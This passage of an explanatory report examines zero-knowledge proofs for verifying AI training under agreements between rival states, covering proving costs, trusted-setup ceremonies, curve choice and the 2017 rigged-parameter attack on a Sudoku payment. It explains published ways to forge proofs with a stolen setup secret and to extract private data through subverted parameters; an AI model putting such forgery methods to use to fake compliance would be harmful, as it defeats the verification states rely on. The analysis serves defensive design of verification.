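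They report that proving takes 41 to 59 seconds for four models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking takes less than half a second. They timed the operations separately on made-up data of the right dimensions and added up the results for each model, rather than proving a test of a real model from start to finish. For some operations, they estimated the time from measurements at other sizes. The sums may therefore leave out costs that appear when all the parts run together.

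The times also exclude the commitment to the weights, which takes about two minutes per billion parameters, or around half an hour for the 13-billion-parameter model. The developer has to do this only once per model, but each proof covers a single text of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a serious test would need many. A thousand such texts at 50 seconds each would take one graphics chip about 14 hours, which would be manageable for a government or a large company.

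Liang and colleagues call zkLLMPoT more efficient than earlier systems because it handles a much larger model in less time than Kaizen takes for one iteration. The comparison is misleading because Kaizen proves that an update followed the training rule, while zkLLMPoT proves only the model's score and nothing about its training. A developer that trained on forbidden data or far beyond an agreed limit could still produce a valid zkLLMPoT proof.

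zkLLMPoT's privacy guarantee assumes that the verifier follows the protocol, although it may try to learn the weights from what it sees. A rival state might also choose its test texts for espionage. Liang and colleagues suggest testing a single text to find out whether a model memorised it, since an unusually low loss is a sign that the text was in the training data. A state could use the same test to find out whether its rival had obtained a particular secret document. The proof would reveal only the score, as promised, but the score is what the spy wants. An agreement would therefore need rules about which texts a verifier may choose.

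### Can proofs follow the arithmetic that chips really use?

Proofs of AI training require so much computation partly because AI chips and proof systems use different arithmetic. Chips train models with floating-point numbers, which they round after every operation, while proof systems work with exact remainders modulo a large prime. Melissaris and colleagues add that floating-point results can differ between types of hardware, so the same training run has no single correct record to check.

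Developers usually solve this by converting every value to a whole number on a fixed scale, so that 1.25 might become 1,250. In Melissaris and colleagues' tests, this changed XGBoost's accuracy by less than one percentage point. The proof then applies to the converted calculation, so a state would have to train its models that way or show that the difference was harmless.

Remainders also make cheating possible. Modulo 101, 60 + 50 equals 9, so a prover could pass off a large total as a small one. Proof systems prevent this with range checks, which show that a number is small enough not to wrap around. A proof about a neural network needs a huge number of these checks.

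Many of these checks are redundant, because another part of the circuit already limits the same number. Xue and colleagues wrote a program that removes a check only if it can show that the remaining ones imply it. On proofs of inference, this reduced proving time by 33% on average and by 73% in the best case. Even if the same savings applied to Kaizen, its proving time would fall from 102 days to only 68, or to 28 at best. Removing a necessary check would also allow forgeries, as the missing checks did in Orchard and in Google's program.

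Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, take a more radical approach by letting both the prover and the verifier calculate approximately. In their protocol, the verifier always accepts an honest prover whose result is within a small distance of the exact answer, and almost always rejects a result that is further away than a second, larger distance. The verifier may accept or reject results in between.

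Every check must now tolerate a small error, and a cheating prover could use a little of this tolerance each time until a seriously wrong result passes. Das and colleagues prevent this by setting the tolerances backward from the input, so that an error too large to accept in the final result almost certainly remains too large at every later check. Their zero-knowledge version needs no ceremony. It remains sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power, so no stolen secret could help anyone forge a proof.

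Their paper is theoretical and has no measurements of whether the method would save time. Training is also a difficult case for the method, because the precision that their security proof requires grows roughly in proportion to the number of sequential steps. Each training iteration of VGG-11 passes forward and backward through 11 layers, so 10,000 iterations take at least 220,000 sequential steps. If every step required just one more bit of precision, each number would need 220,000 bits, while AI chips typically use 32 or fewer. That much precision is known to be enough, but less might do. A prover could instead prove each iteration separately, but then the two states would have to decide how much error to allow per iteration, and a cheat might use that allowance to steer the training.

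Another disadvantage of the zero-knowledge version is that the two sides exchange more data as the prover's private input grows. For a proof of training, that input includes the training data.

### What would a ceremony buy?

A ceremony allows the use of proofs that are very short and quick to check, but it does not make them quick to produce. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023) reports that proving a result from the image-recognition network VGG16 with plain Groth16 would take more than a decade. A specialised system for such networks was about 18,000 times as efficient, which would cut a decade to roughly five hours. Most of that saving came from a better way to describe the network's calculations.

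Short proofs are valuable on a blockchain because thousands of computers must store and check every proof, and users pay for the space and computing time. An agreement between two states has only two verifiers, both governments with large computers. A 20-megabyte proof that takes half a second to check would be a negligible burden for them. Even the 350-megabyte proof from Garg's system took only 30 seconds to check.

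Two governments could keep the proofs for separate iterations separate instead of combining them. If each of 10,000 iterations had its own 20-megabyte proof, the proofs would take up 200 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. If each proof took half a second to check, one computer could check them all in less than an hour and a half.

Short proofs could still be useful if the states wanted the public or many other countries to check the results, because anyone could verify one on a phone. A cautious developer might also prefer a short proof because it leaves less room to smuggle out data. An insider could hide part of the model in the random-looking numbers of a 20-megabyte proof, but very little in a proof made of three curve points.

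With a ceremony, however, each state would have to trust that the setup secret was gone for as long as the agreement lasted. Groth16 would also need a new Phase 2 whenever a developer changed the training procedure that the circuit describes, which happens constantly. A transparent system avoids both problems, and for two governments this matters far more than the storage and computing time a ceremony would save. Switching from KZG to Pedersen commitments would not protect against quantum computers, however, because both depend on elliptic curves.

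### How wrapping brings the ceremony back

A state could choose a transparent system and still end up depending on a ceremony. Developers often make a long transparent proof first and then wrap it in a short Groth16 proof:

1. The prover produces a transparent proof of the original statement.
2. Programmers write the transparent system's checking procedure as a Groth16 circuit.
3. The prover uses Groth16 to prove that it has a transparent proof that passes this procedure.
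4. The verifier receives and checks only the Groth16 proof.

Checking a transparent proof takes far less work than the original computation, so a Groth16 circuit that does this check can be fairly small even if the training run was enormous. SP1, the software Google used for its quantum circuits, works this way.

Wrapping a transparent proof in a Groth16 proof makes the final proof short, but anyone who knows the Groth16 setup secret can forge the outer proof without producing a transparent proof or training a model. The verifier checks only the outer proof, so it would not detect that the inner one was missing. The wrapped proof is sound only if both proof systems are sound.

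A verifier could avoid this by asking for the transparent proof as well, or instead, but that works only if the transparent proof is zero-knowledge. SP1's inner proofs are not, so a state that handed one over might reveal parts of its model or data. The states would need a transparent system that provides privacy without the wrapper.

A wrapper does not have to use Groth16, either. The system that Wang used for DeepSeek-V3 combines proofs with Pickles, software from the Mina blockchain. Pickles alternates between the two Pasta curves. A proof on one curve shows that the prover has checked a proof on the other, and the last step produces a compact proof of everything before it. Pickles requires no pairing or setup secret, but checking its final proof takes more work than checking a Groth16 proof.

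If two states chose a Groth16 wrapper anyway, they would need to hold a ceremony for it. They could then change their training programs without repeating the ceremony, as Google did when it corrected its program. But repairing a fault in the transparent system's checking procedure would change the Groth16 circuit, so the states would have to hold a new Phase 2 together before either could rely on the other's proofs again.

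## How could two rival states generate parameters together?

Two rival states could generate parameters with the protocol that blockchain projects already use. Each would be safe from the other's forgeries as long as its own secret was random and never leaked, so neither would have to trust the other. Nobody seems to have published a plan for such a ceremony. Wang and colleagues list more than 40 ceremonies, none between governments. If only the two states need to believe the proofs, a simpler arrangement protects both just as well. The main reason to hold a joint ceremony is so that other countries can believe the proofs too.

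### Precedents from nuclear arms control

The closest published idea is in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025), which proposes that states track their warheads in a confidential database and prove in zero knowledge that every update obeys the treaty. The proofs are zkSNARKs, the family of short proofs that includes Groth16, and many zkSNARK systems need a setup secret. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten) suggests a way for a state to commit cryptographically to a declaration of its sensitive sites and disclose it in stages.

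An older scheme is more like a ceremony. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Verification of Arms Control Treaties*, the laboratories' engineers built an unattended seismic station in the late 1970s, when governments were negotiating tighter limits on underground nuclear tests. When such a station stands on the territory of the state being monitored, that state (the host) wants to read everything the station sends, in case it is also being used to spy. The state receiving the data (the monitor) wants to be sure the host has not altered them.

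Simmons (1988), a Sandia mathematician, describes a solution in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*. He chains several authentication channels, which are ways of marking data with a secret key so that the recipient can detect changes. Each party supplies one channel and needs to trust only that one. The data stay readable to everyone, and nobody can forge them undetectably unless all the parties collude. Simmons also claims that no party acting alone can reduce the others' confidence, and that the data can convince an outside arbiter.

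A ceremony works on the same principle, since a forger needs every contributor's secret and each contributor can rely on its own. Contributors can also delete their secrets the same day, whereas monitoring equipment must keep its keys for as long as it sends data, which gives spies years to steal them. Simmons assumed that the sensors worked and that cheats could tamper only with the data. A ceremony is similarly limited because it protects only the parameters.

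Two governments might prefer to start with a ceremony on which their security did not depend. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones. Two states could similarly hold their first ceremony for proofs about a small model that both had already published, so that a forged proof would do no harm. They would have to reveal much less than the United States and the Soviet Union, which told each other where their weapons bases were.

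### The ceremony step by step

Suppose two states, A and B, have decided to use Groth16. They could proceed as follows:

1. A and B agree on the curve, the circuit and a written specification of the ceremony.
2. Each state writes its own program from the specification. They run both programs on the same made-up secrets and confirm that the results are identical.
3. A draws a real secret, updates the list of powers, publishes the new list with a proof of knowledge, and deletes the secret. B then does the same.
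4. They multiply in a value from a public random beacon.
5. Each state checks the transcript with its own software and keeps a complete copy.
6. They repeat the contributions, the beacon and the checks for Phase 2.
7. They write a hash of the final parameters into the agreement.

In the small example, A would be the contributor who drew 7 and B the one who drew 5. The states don't need a coordinator, because they can pass the lists directly to each other.

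The hash would fit on one line of the agreement, and anyone could use it to detect a substituted parameter file. The states should also keep the whole transcript, which private projects have often failed to do. Wang and colleagues found that within a few years many had lost the intermediate lists and some had lost even the final parameters.

The contributions and checks are established cryptography, and the security proof by Kohlweiss and colleagues covers them. The rest of the plan is an untested extrapolation. The smallest ceremony that Wang and colleagues list had five contributors, who did not have to assume that a foreign intelligence service was trying to steal their secrets. Each of them processed 370 gigabytes and worked for about 14 hours, which shows that a few contributors can handle a large job.

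The ceremony would be secure without the beacon, but including it might help politically, because A could not then complain that B had gone last and picked a result it liked. A state doesn't have to check the whole transcript to protect itself. Kohlweiss and colleagues point out that contributors who trust their own update can start checking from there. But other countries would want to check everything, so A and B should make sure the earlier part is valid too.

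The arrangement avoids a problem that has troubled nuclear inspectors. When they measure a warhead, both sides have to trust the same equipment. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, write that the host's first concern is to protect any sensitive information the equipment collects. The monitor has to worry that the host has rigged the readings. In a ceremony, each state computes its contribution on machines it has chosen itself, and the two states exchange only the results.

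Some of the software is harder to separate. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) warns that a state helping to develop a verification tool could hide a back door in it and later use that back door to feign compliance. The paper recommends developing such tools in the open and offering large rewards for finding bugs. In a ceremony, A's program never handles B's secret, so a back door in A's program could not reveal that secret. But both states must use the same circuit, and a missing check in the circuit could let either of them forge proofs.

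Bucknall and colleagues still consider verification one of the less difficult areas for rivals to work on together. Verification mostly confirms claims a state has already made, so joint research is less likely to help a rival build more powerful AI. They compare it to the Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries fly over each other's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution and lets the observed country inspect the aircraft before the flight.

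### Who chooses the curve?

Each state may suspect the other of proposing a curve with a hidden weakness. Dual_EC, a random number generator in a 2006 American standard, is a precedent for this fear. Wang and colleagues call it a notorious example of a system that anyone can break if they know the relation between its two published points. Kohlweiss and colleagues assume in their security proof that nobody has tampered with the curve. They advise real projects to examine the curve, but expect this to be easier than checking a setup because a curve usually has no secret behind it.

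Zcash and Ethereum both use a curve called BLS12-381, and its designer explained how he chose it. eth2book's *Technical Overview* credits the design to Sean Bowe, in early 2017. A single number, u, determines the two primes that define the curve's arithmetic. One of them, r, is the number at which hidden values wrap around, like the 101 in the examples. The other, q, does the same for the coordinates of the points. Sakemi, Kanno and Wahby (2026), in *Pairing-Friendly Curves*, a draft internet standard, give the formulas:

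r = u⁴ − u² + 1

q = (u − 1)² × r / 3 + u

If u is 4, for example, r is 241 and q is 727. Both are prime, as they must be, but they are much too small to be secure.

Electric Coin Company's *BLS12-381* lists what Bowe wanted from the curve. For security, q had to be close to 2³⁸⁴. He aimed for an r of about 2²⁵⁵, which suits computers' 64-bit units. He also needed r − 1 to be divisible by a large power of two, which speeds up calculations with long polynomials. The parameter u had to have few ones in binary, because each additional one slows down the pairing.

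Of the numbers that met his conditions, Bowe chose the one with the fewest 1s in binary and the largest q. It is −d201000000010000 in hexadecimal, and only six of its 64 binary digits are 1s. Fewer than 170 million numbers of up to 64 binary digits have six 1s or fewer, counting both positive and negative numbers, so either state could repeat the search on an ordinary computer and check whether it leads to the same curve.

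In theory, Bowe could have chosen his conditions to produce a particular curve, but conditions this ordinary leave little room for that. A bigger worry is a weakness that affects many curves of the same kind. In 2016 Kim and Barbulescu published a faster attack on several families of curves with pairings. Cryptographers had believed that breaking an older curve, BN254, would take about 2¹²⁸ steps. Sakemi and colleagues now estimate no more than 2¹⁰⁰, about 268 million times fewer.

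They cite an estimate that breaking BLS12-381 would take 2¹²⁶ steps, slightly below their target of 2¹²⁸, but they make an exception because so many systems already use the curve. They also recommend a larger curve, BN462. Anyone who broke the curve used in a ceremony could compute tau from the published points, even if every contributor had been honest. States that expect an agreement to last for decades might therefore prefer BN462, although their proofs would take longer to make.

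One argument for BLS12-381 is that A and B could build on an existing ceremony. Filecoin, a data-storage network, collected 19 Phase 1 contributions on this curve, each taking about three hours and involving 77 gigabytes of data. If A and B added their secrets to Filecoin's final list, a forger would also need the secrets behind those 19 contributions. They could not do the same with the Perpetual Powers of Tau, because it uses the weaker BN254 curve and, according to Wang and colleagues, researchers have not yet found an efficient way to transfer parameters from one curve to another.

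### Only one secret to steal

To rely on A's proofs, B must believe that its own secret was random, that nobody copied it before B deleted it, and that the final parameters include it. B must also trust the curve, the proof system and the circuit. B does not have to trust A's behaviour during the ceremony, because even if A kept its own secret, A would still lack B's factor of tau. A can rely on B's proofs for the same reasons.

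With only two contributors, however, A can forge any proof it likes once it has B's secret as well as its own. B's secret is a 32-byte number, which a bugged computer could transmit almost instantly. A's intelligence service would also know roughly when to look for it. If B's turn took three hours, as turns in Filecoin's ceremony did, the number might be in the computer's memory for most of that time.

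B can make theft harder by contributing several times. It could set up three teams at different sites, with different computers and software, and have each team add its own secret. A would then have to steal all three. If A had a one in ten chance of stealing each secret, and the thefts were independent, its chance of stealing all three would be one in a thousand. In reality the thefts would not be fully independent, because a spy in the office supervising the teams might be able to reach them all.

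Other contributors can add protection. This table shows whose secrets a forger would need to obtain, either from their owners or by theft.

| Contributors | Secrets A needs to deceive B | Secrets needed to deceive an outside country |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | B's | A's and B's |
| A and three teams from B | Those of B's three teams | A's and those of B's three teams, all under two governments |
| A, B and ten companies that A controls | B's | A's, B's and the companies', all under two governments |
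| A, B and a neutral state | B's and the neutral state's | A's, B's and the neutral state's |
| A and B, starting from Filecoin's list | B's and those behind 19 earlier contributions | A's, B's and those behind 19 earlier contributions |

Ten companies under A's control may count as only one contributor, because A's government could order them all to save their secrets and hand them over. If the government had supplied their computers, it might be able to get the secrets without an order. Universities and private citizens could face the same pressure.

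Wang and colleagues therefore recommend contributors with different interests who live far apart. They note that Zcash's first ceremony included Edward Snowden, who had leaked documents about American surveillance, and Peter Todd, a critic of Zcash. For a ceremony between states, the most useful additional contributors would be people or governments that neither A nor B could command and that had reasons to distrust both.

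A and B do not have to agree on who is trustworthy, because adding a contributor who is dishonest or whom spies have hacked does not weaken the parameters. Each state could invite whomever it wanted, and the only drawback would be the time needed to compute and check the extra contributions.

### Convincing other countries

Rivals may both want to deceive everyone else, since each might want to train models beyond the agreed limits while assuring its allies and the public that it was complying. If A and B were the only contributors, they could multiply their secrets together and forge whatever proofs they needed.

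Other governments would have good reason to ask for evidence of their own. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes an AI agreement between two powers but says that a real one would depend on other states that host chips and cloud services. These states cannot tell from the transcript whether A and B pooled their secrets. They have to either trust that A and B did not or contribute to the parameters themselves. A state that contributes gets the same protection that A and B have, even if those two collude.

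The outside state should contribute before the first proofs, because a later contribution does not repair earlier ones. Suppose the setup secret was 35, and a third state, C, multiplies it by 2 a year later. The new secret is 70. The polynomial X² + 1 from the forgery example looks different under the two sets of parameters:

| | Old parameters (secret 35) | New parameters (secret 70) |
|---|---|---|
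| Commitment to X² + 1 | 14 | 53 |
| Honest witness that its value at 2 is 5 | 37 | 72 |

The old commitment and witness fail the check under the new parameters, and so does the forgery with the witness 54. C can therefore check last year's proofs only against last year's parameters, and A and B could have forged those proofs together.

A and B would have to commit to their data again and make new proofs to convince C, so they would need to have kept the data and the records of their training runs. They would also have to show that the new commitments contained the same data as the old ones. They could prepare for this by publishing a hash of the data, mixed with a random number, when they made the original commitments. A hash does not depend on the setup secret, so pooling their secrets would not help them change the data afterwards.

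A late contribution takes even more work with Groth16, because C would have to contribute to Phase 1, and every statement would then need a new Phase 2.

### A simpler arrangement for two states

A and B could also avoid a joint ceremony if each made the parameters for the proofs it receives from the other. Each state would know the setup secret behind its own parameters, but it would gain nothing by forging a proof to itself.

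This protects B from A's forgeries just as well as a ceremony with two contributors. In both cases, A can deceive B only by stealing B's secret, and B can divide that secret among several teams. To protect its private data, A would have to check that B's parameters had the correct form before using them.

The arrangement is also easier to maintain. If B suspected a theft, it could issue new parameters immediately, without asking A to take part in another ceremony. If the states found a mistake in a Groth16 circuit, each could run the new Phase 2 by itself once they had agreed on the corrected circuit.

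However, A's proof would no longer convince everyone. An outside country that sees a valid proof under B's parameters cannot tell whether A followed the rules or somebody used B's secret. If the two states wanted to deceive that country, B could give the secret to A.

The proofs would also be weaker evidence in a dispute between A and B. Suppose B published a proof that A's model had scored dangerously high on a weapons test. An arbiter would have to consider that B might have forged it. A digital signature from A would help by showing that A had made the claim itself. A joint ceremony would help too, because B could not forge the proof without A's secret.

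It would be harder to settle a dispute in which B accused A of training beyond the limit and A responded with a proof of compliance that B had previously accepted. B would have had little reason to forge a proof in A's favour, but it could claim that A had stolen its secret and used it to forge the proof. A ceremony between only A and B would not prevent B from making this claim. The arbiter would have firmer evidence if a neutral state or the arbiter itself had also contributed.

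Separate parameters become less convenient as more states join. With two states, each proof has only one recipient, so there is no extra work. With ten, each state would have to prove every statement nine times, once for each of the others. Wrapping would reduce this work, because a state could do the hard part, proving the training run, only once in a long transparent proof and then put that proof in nine different Groth16 wrappers.

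A and B therefore have little reason to hold a joint ceremony if they only want to convince each other. A joint ceremony is more useful in an agreement that has many members or relies on an outside arbiter, as long as others contribute too.

### If a state refuses to take part

Blockchain projects can exclude a contributor who misses a time limit and carry on, but two states running a ceremony cannot, because excluding B would leave A with the entire secret.

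B can therefore stop the ceremony by refusing its turn, but it cannot do any other damage. A's secret does not leak, and A's contribution remains valid, so B could return months later and continue from the same list. B also cannot withdraw a contribution it has already made. If B leaves the agreement, its secret remains a factor of tau, and the other members can keep using the parameters.

Refusal to take part becomes more dangerous once the agreement is in force. Suppose the states discover a fault in their Groth16 circuit that B has been using to forge proofs. Repairing the circuit requires a new Phase 2, and B could keep the faulty version in use by finding reasons not to attend.

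To deal with this, the agreement could allow either state to make its own parameters for the proofs it receives if the other misses a deadline. The states could also choose PlonK, whose universal parameters would let them correct the circuit without new contributions, although B could still refuse to approve the correction.

### If a state says the ceremony was compromised

A state might announce years later that its secret had leaked, either because this was true or because it wanted an excuse to stop accepting its rival's proofs.

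A contributor can prove that its secret still exists by publishing it. If A revealed the 7, anyone could check this by adding up seven copies of [1] and comparing the result with the point in A's contribution. This would also prove that A had failed to delete the secret. If A no longer has the number, it cannot prove that somebody else copied it, and B cannot prove that nobody did.

Publishing the 7 would not affect B's confidence in A's proofs, because A would still not know B's secret. But B might have kept its own secret, in which case it could now combine the two to forge proofs. A would lose its protection, and every outside country would have to trust B alone. By acting alone, A could therefore make other countries doubt B's proofs, which Simmons claimed was impossible in his scheme. An honest neutral contributor would prevent this, because B would still lack that contributor's secret.

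Someone who knew all of tau could prove it by opening one commitment to two different values at the same point, but a forger would have no reason to.

The agreement would need a rule for claims that the secret has been stolen, when nobody can confirm or refute them. If a claim suspended all proofs until the states had held a new ceremony, either state could escape verification by making one. If the old parameters stayed in use, a state that had stolen the secret could continue to forge proofs. A better rule would let the state that made the claim issue its own parameters at once and require its rival to use them until a new ceremony was complete. The two states could then keep checking each other, but other countries could not rely on the proofs again until after that ceremony.

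## Could rigged parameters expose the secrets of the state making the proof?

If a rival supplied the public parameters, it could have rigged them so that an honest proof reveals part of the model or training data of the state making the proof. The prover can prevent this by checking the parameters before using them, without trusting anyone who made them. An attack from 2017 shows what can happen if the prover skips the checks.

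### The buyer who read a Sudoku solution without paying

In 2011 Gregory Maxwell proposed the zero-knowledge contingent payment, a way to sell information for bitcoins without trusting the other side. Five years later he and Sean Bowe demonstrated it with the solution to a Sudoku puzzle:

1. The seller encrypts the solution and sends it to the buyer with a hash of the key.
2. The seller proves in zero knowledge that the encrypted message contains a correct solution and that the hash belongs to its key.
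3. The buyer offers a payment that the seller can collect only by publishing the key.
4. The seller publishes the key and collects the money, and the buyer decrypts the solution.

Only the buyer needed to believe the proof, so the buyer made the parameters, which protected the buyer from forgeries. Two states could do the same, each making the parameters for the proofs it receives. But Campanelli, Gennaro and colleagues showed in *Zero-Knowledge Contingent Payments Revisited* (2017) that a buyer could rig the parameters, learn part of the solution from the proof, and never pay.

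The seller's program stored each cell of the puzzle as a row of private values, one for each possible digit. The value was 1 for the digit in the cell and 0 for the others. To compute a point of the proof, the program multiplied each private value by a matching parameter and added up the results. It then added a random multiple of a separate blinding parameter to hide the sum.

Suppose a small Sudoku uses only the digits 1 to 4 and the cell contains a 3, so its private values are 0, 0, 1 and 0. All arithmetic is again modulo 101.

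| | Honest parameters | Rigged parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters for the digits 1 to 4 | 12, 30, 45, 8 | 0, 0, 5, 0 |
| Blinding parameter | 7 | 0 |
| Seller's random number | 20 | 20 |
| Number hidden in the proof | 45 + 20 × 7 = 84 | 5 + 20 × 0 = 5 |

The buyer learns nothing from the 84, because a seller whose cell contained a 2 would have got the same result with the random number 51. With the rigged parameters, the result is 5 if the cell contains a 3 and 0 if it doesn't. The buyer sees only a curve point, but can compare it with [5] and [0]. In an ordinary Sudoku, the buyer has a one in nine chance of learning the digit this way, and otherwise learns only that it isn't a 3.

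Two simpler attacks failed. The buyer could have replaced the circuit with one that outputs the solution, but the seller's program computed the circuit's polynomials itself and would have detected the change. The buyer could also have set tau to the number that represents one step of the computation in the polynomials. The resulting proof would have leaked a value, but the program tested its proofs before sending them, and this one would have failed. In the attack that worked, the buyer set so many other parameters to zero that both sides of the verifier's main equation came to zero, and the proof passed the test.

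Campanelli and colleagues ran their attack against the seller's unmodified program. Princeton CITP's *Breaking, fixing, and extending zero-knowledge contingent payments* (2017) explains that the fault was in the version that trusted the buyer with the setup. The attack did not refute Maxwell's original idea.

A state could use the same trick on a proof of training. If the weights were whole numbers from 0 to 255, the state could give four of them the parameters 1, 256, 256² and 256³, and set all the other parameters to zero. It would then try up to 4.3 billion combinations until one matched the proof. Stealing a model with a billion weights this way would take 250 million proofs, each with newly rigged parameters. But even a few values from a secret data set might be worth stealing.

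### What the usual definition leaves out

The usual definition of zero knowledge does not rule out this attack, because it assumes honestly made parameters. The simulator in that definition generates its own parameters along with the trapdoor, so the definition guarantees nothing about proofs made with rigged parameters.

Bellare, Fuchsbauer and Scafuro (2016), in *NIZKs with an Untrusted CRS*, asked how much security can survive if an attacker makes the parameters. They were responding to Dual_EC, the random number generator with a back door. Its designers at the US National Security Agency had said only that they generated its two points "in a secure, classified way". The paper defines two stronger properties:

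- **Subversion soundness:** An attacker who makes the parameters in any way it likes still cannot produce an acceptable proof of a false statement.
- **Subversion zero knowledge:** For every attacker who makes parameters, there is a simulator that can imitate everything the attacker sees, including the proofs, without the private data.

Either property is easy to achieve alone. A prover could publish its private data as the proof, which would be sound under any parameters but not private. Or the verifier could accept an empty message as proof of anything, which would be private but useless. Bellare and colleagues therefore studied combinations of properties, some of which include witness indistinguishability, a weaker kind of privacy in which the verifier cannot tell which of two valid sets of private data the prover used.

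| Combination | Can a proof system have it? |
|---|---|
| Subversion soundness and ordinary zero knowledge | No, unless the verifier could check the statement without a proof |
| Ordinary soundness and subversion zero knowledge | Yes, under a strong assumption about what attackers know |
| Subversion soundness, and witness indistinguishability under any parameters | Yes, under a standard assumption |
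| Ordinary soundness and zero knowledge, and witness indistinguishability under any parameters | Yes, if any system has ordinary soundness and zero knowledge |

### Why the verifier can't have the same protection

The combination a verifier would most like to have is impossible because of the simulator. Suppose a system has ordinary zero knowledge, and somebody uses its simulator to produce a proof of a false statement, such as that a million-step training run took only half a million steps.

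If the verifier would accept the simulated proof, the system lacks subversion soundness, because a cheating prover can run the simulator, publish the parameters it creates, and keep the trapdoor to forge proofs.

If the verifier would reject a simulated proof of a false statement, the simulator's proofs pass only for true statements. Anyone could then find out whether a statement was true by running the simulator and testing the result, without a proof from the developer. Nobody knows how to discover a secret model's training history this way, so a useful proof of training has to fall under the first case.

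In any system where the prover sends a single message and someone else makes the parameters, not just KZG or Groth16, zero knowledge gives that party a way to forge proofs. Transparent systems avoid the problem because neither state chooses their parameters.

### What the prover has to check

Bellare and colleagues showed that a proof system can have both soundness and subversion zero knowledge, but their system does not have short proofs. *On Subversion-Resistant SNARKs* (Abdolmaleki, Lipmaa and colleagues, 2020), the full version of a 2017 paper, adapted Groth16 by adding parameters and a procedure for checking them. According to Fuchsbauer, the 2017 version needed two more points for every multiplication in the statement. He proved that Groth16's existing parameters are enough for subversion zero knowledge. For BCTV14, the system behind the Sudoku sale and Zcash's first payments, he added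 only four points.

Before making its first Groth16 proof, the prover uses pairings to check the following:

1. The base point in each of the two groups is not zero.
2. Alpha, beta, gamma and delta are not zero, and tau is not one of the numbers that stand for a step of the computation.
3. The powers of tau form a correct list in both groups.
4. The remaining points for making proofs have the right form. Each point for a private value, for example, must combine the secrets with the agreed circuit's polynomials in the way that Phase 2 requires.
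5. The points for checking proofs come from the same secrets and the same circuit.

Groth16 uses delta to hide the prover's private data. Two of the proof's three points encode the numbers A and B, and the prover adds a separate random multiple of delta to each number. If delta is not zero, this makes A and B completely random, and the verifier's equation then determines the third number, C. The proof therefore has the same probability distribution whichever valid private data the prover used.

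This gives witness indistinguishability, which is little help to someone selling a Sudoku solution because most puzzles have no second solution to confuse it with. The point that hides C might still reveal something the buyer could not have calculated.

To rule this out, Fuchsbauer assumes that nobody can produce the points [1], [tau] and [tau²] without knowing tau. He uses this assumption twice to show that whoever made a valid set of parameters must know both tau and delta. Someone who knows those two numbers can make proofs without the private data, so they learn nothing from receiving one.

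The Sudoku buyer's parameters would have failed these checks immediately, because the blinding parameters and the entire list of powers were zero. Campanelli and colleagues considered a full check too slow for a Sudoku sale, estimating that it would take more than an hour, while the proof itself took 5.5 seconds. They instead suggested checking little more than whether certain points were nonzero, and changing the sale so that witness indistinguishability would be enough. Fuchsbauer (2019) showed in *WI is Not Enough* that these faster repairs were flawed.

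The full check is more practical for a state, which has to check the parameters only once and can then use them for many proofs. At the speed Campanelli and colleagues measured, one computer would take about 98 days to check parameters for 268 million multiplications. But the state could divide the work among many computers, and batching would remove most of the pairings.

### Privacy when every contributor is dishonest

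Parameters can pass all these checks even if every contributor to the ceremony kept their secret instead of destroying it, but the prover's data are still safe. Bowe, Gabizon and Green proved this for the protocol behind Zcash's first ceremony. According to Fuchsbauer, their proof treats the hash function as a random oracle and does not need his assumption about tau. The proof allows a small error, which shrinks more slowly than cryptographers usually require. Kohlweiss and colleagues later proved the corresponding result for Groth16 ceremonies.

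Running the ceremony protocol would also have protected the Sudoku seller. Electric Coin Company's *Pay-to-sudoku Revisited* points out that the protocol guarantees zero knowledge even if the buyer is the only participant, because the transcript shows that the parameters have the correct structure.

The prover and the verifier therefore need different safeguards. If A is the prover, it can protect its model by checking the parameters with its own software, even if B made every contribution. If B is the verifier, no test of the parameters is enough, and at least one contributor's secret must never have been revealed. Bellare and colleagues doubted that the public could count on this, since companies had helped the National Security Agency weaken cryptography, willingly or under court orders. B, however, can contribute a secret itself.

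Parameters that allow forgery can still protect privacy, as the ones Veil Cash used show. Gamma and delta were both 1, which let anyone forge a withdrawal. Because neither value was zero, the parameters could have passed all the prover's checks, and honest proofs would still have hidden the customers' private data.

A has to check the parameters before it sends the first proof, because new parameters can protect B from later forgeries but can't undo what an earlier proof revealed to B. A can easily show that somebody tampered with the parameters, since an arbiter who repeats the failed check will get the same result, but a claim that somebody stole a setup secret is much harder to settle.

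Subversion zero knowledge does not cover a rival that has useful information from elsewhere, which cryptographers call auxiliary input. For example, B might copy a list of powers from another ceremony without knowing its tau. Fuchsbauer's argument that B learns nothing new would then not apply. *On QA-NIZK in the BPK Model* (Abdolmaleki, Lipmaa and colleagues, 2018) shows that this restriction is part of what subversion zero knowledge means. The restriction limits what researchers have proved, but it is not a known way to steal data. A complete ceremony transcript helps because it contains evidence that each contributor knew their own secret.

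### Leaks that no parameter check prevents

Correct parameters do not protect a state's secrets if its proving software is faulty. Suppose the seller in the Sudoku example had correct parameters but a poor random number generator, and the buyer guessed that the random number was 20. The buyer could subtract 20 × 7 from the hidden 84 and get 45, which is the parameter for the digit 3. A back door could also make the software choose predictable numbers, and its proofs would still pass the verifier's test. A state should therefore write its own proving software or thoroughly inspect the software it uses, as it would for a ceremony.

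Commitments can also leak information. In the simplest form of KZG, the commitment to X² + 1 is always [14] when tau is 35, so anyone who guesses the polynomial can check the guess by computing its commitment. If A committed to its training data this way, B could find out whether A had used a particular public data set. A can prevent this by mixing a random number into the commitment.

Zero knowledge also does not hide what the statement itself reveals, and statements that are harmless separately can reveal more together. Suppose A proved that ten training runs took 900,000 steps in total, and later that nine of them took 700,000. B would then know by subtraction that the tenth took 200,000. A could avoid this by proving only that each run stayed below the agreed limit.

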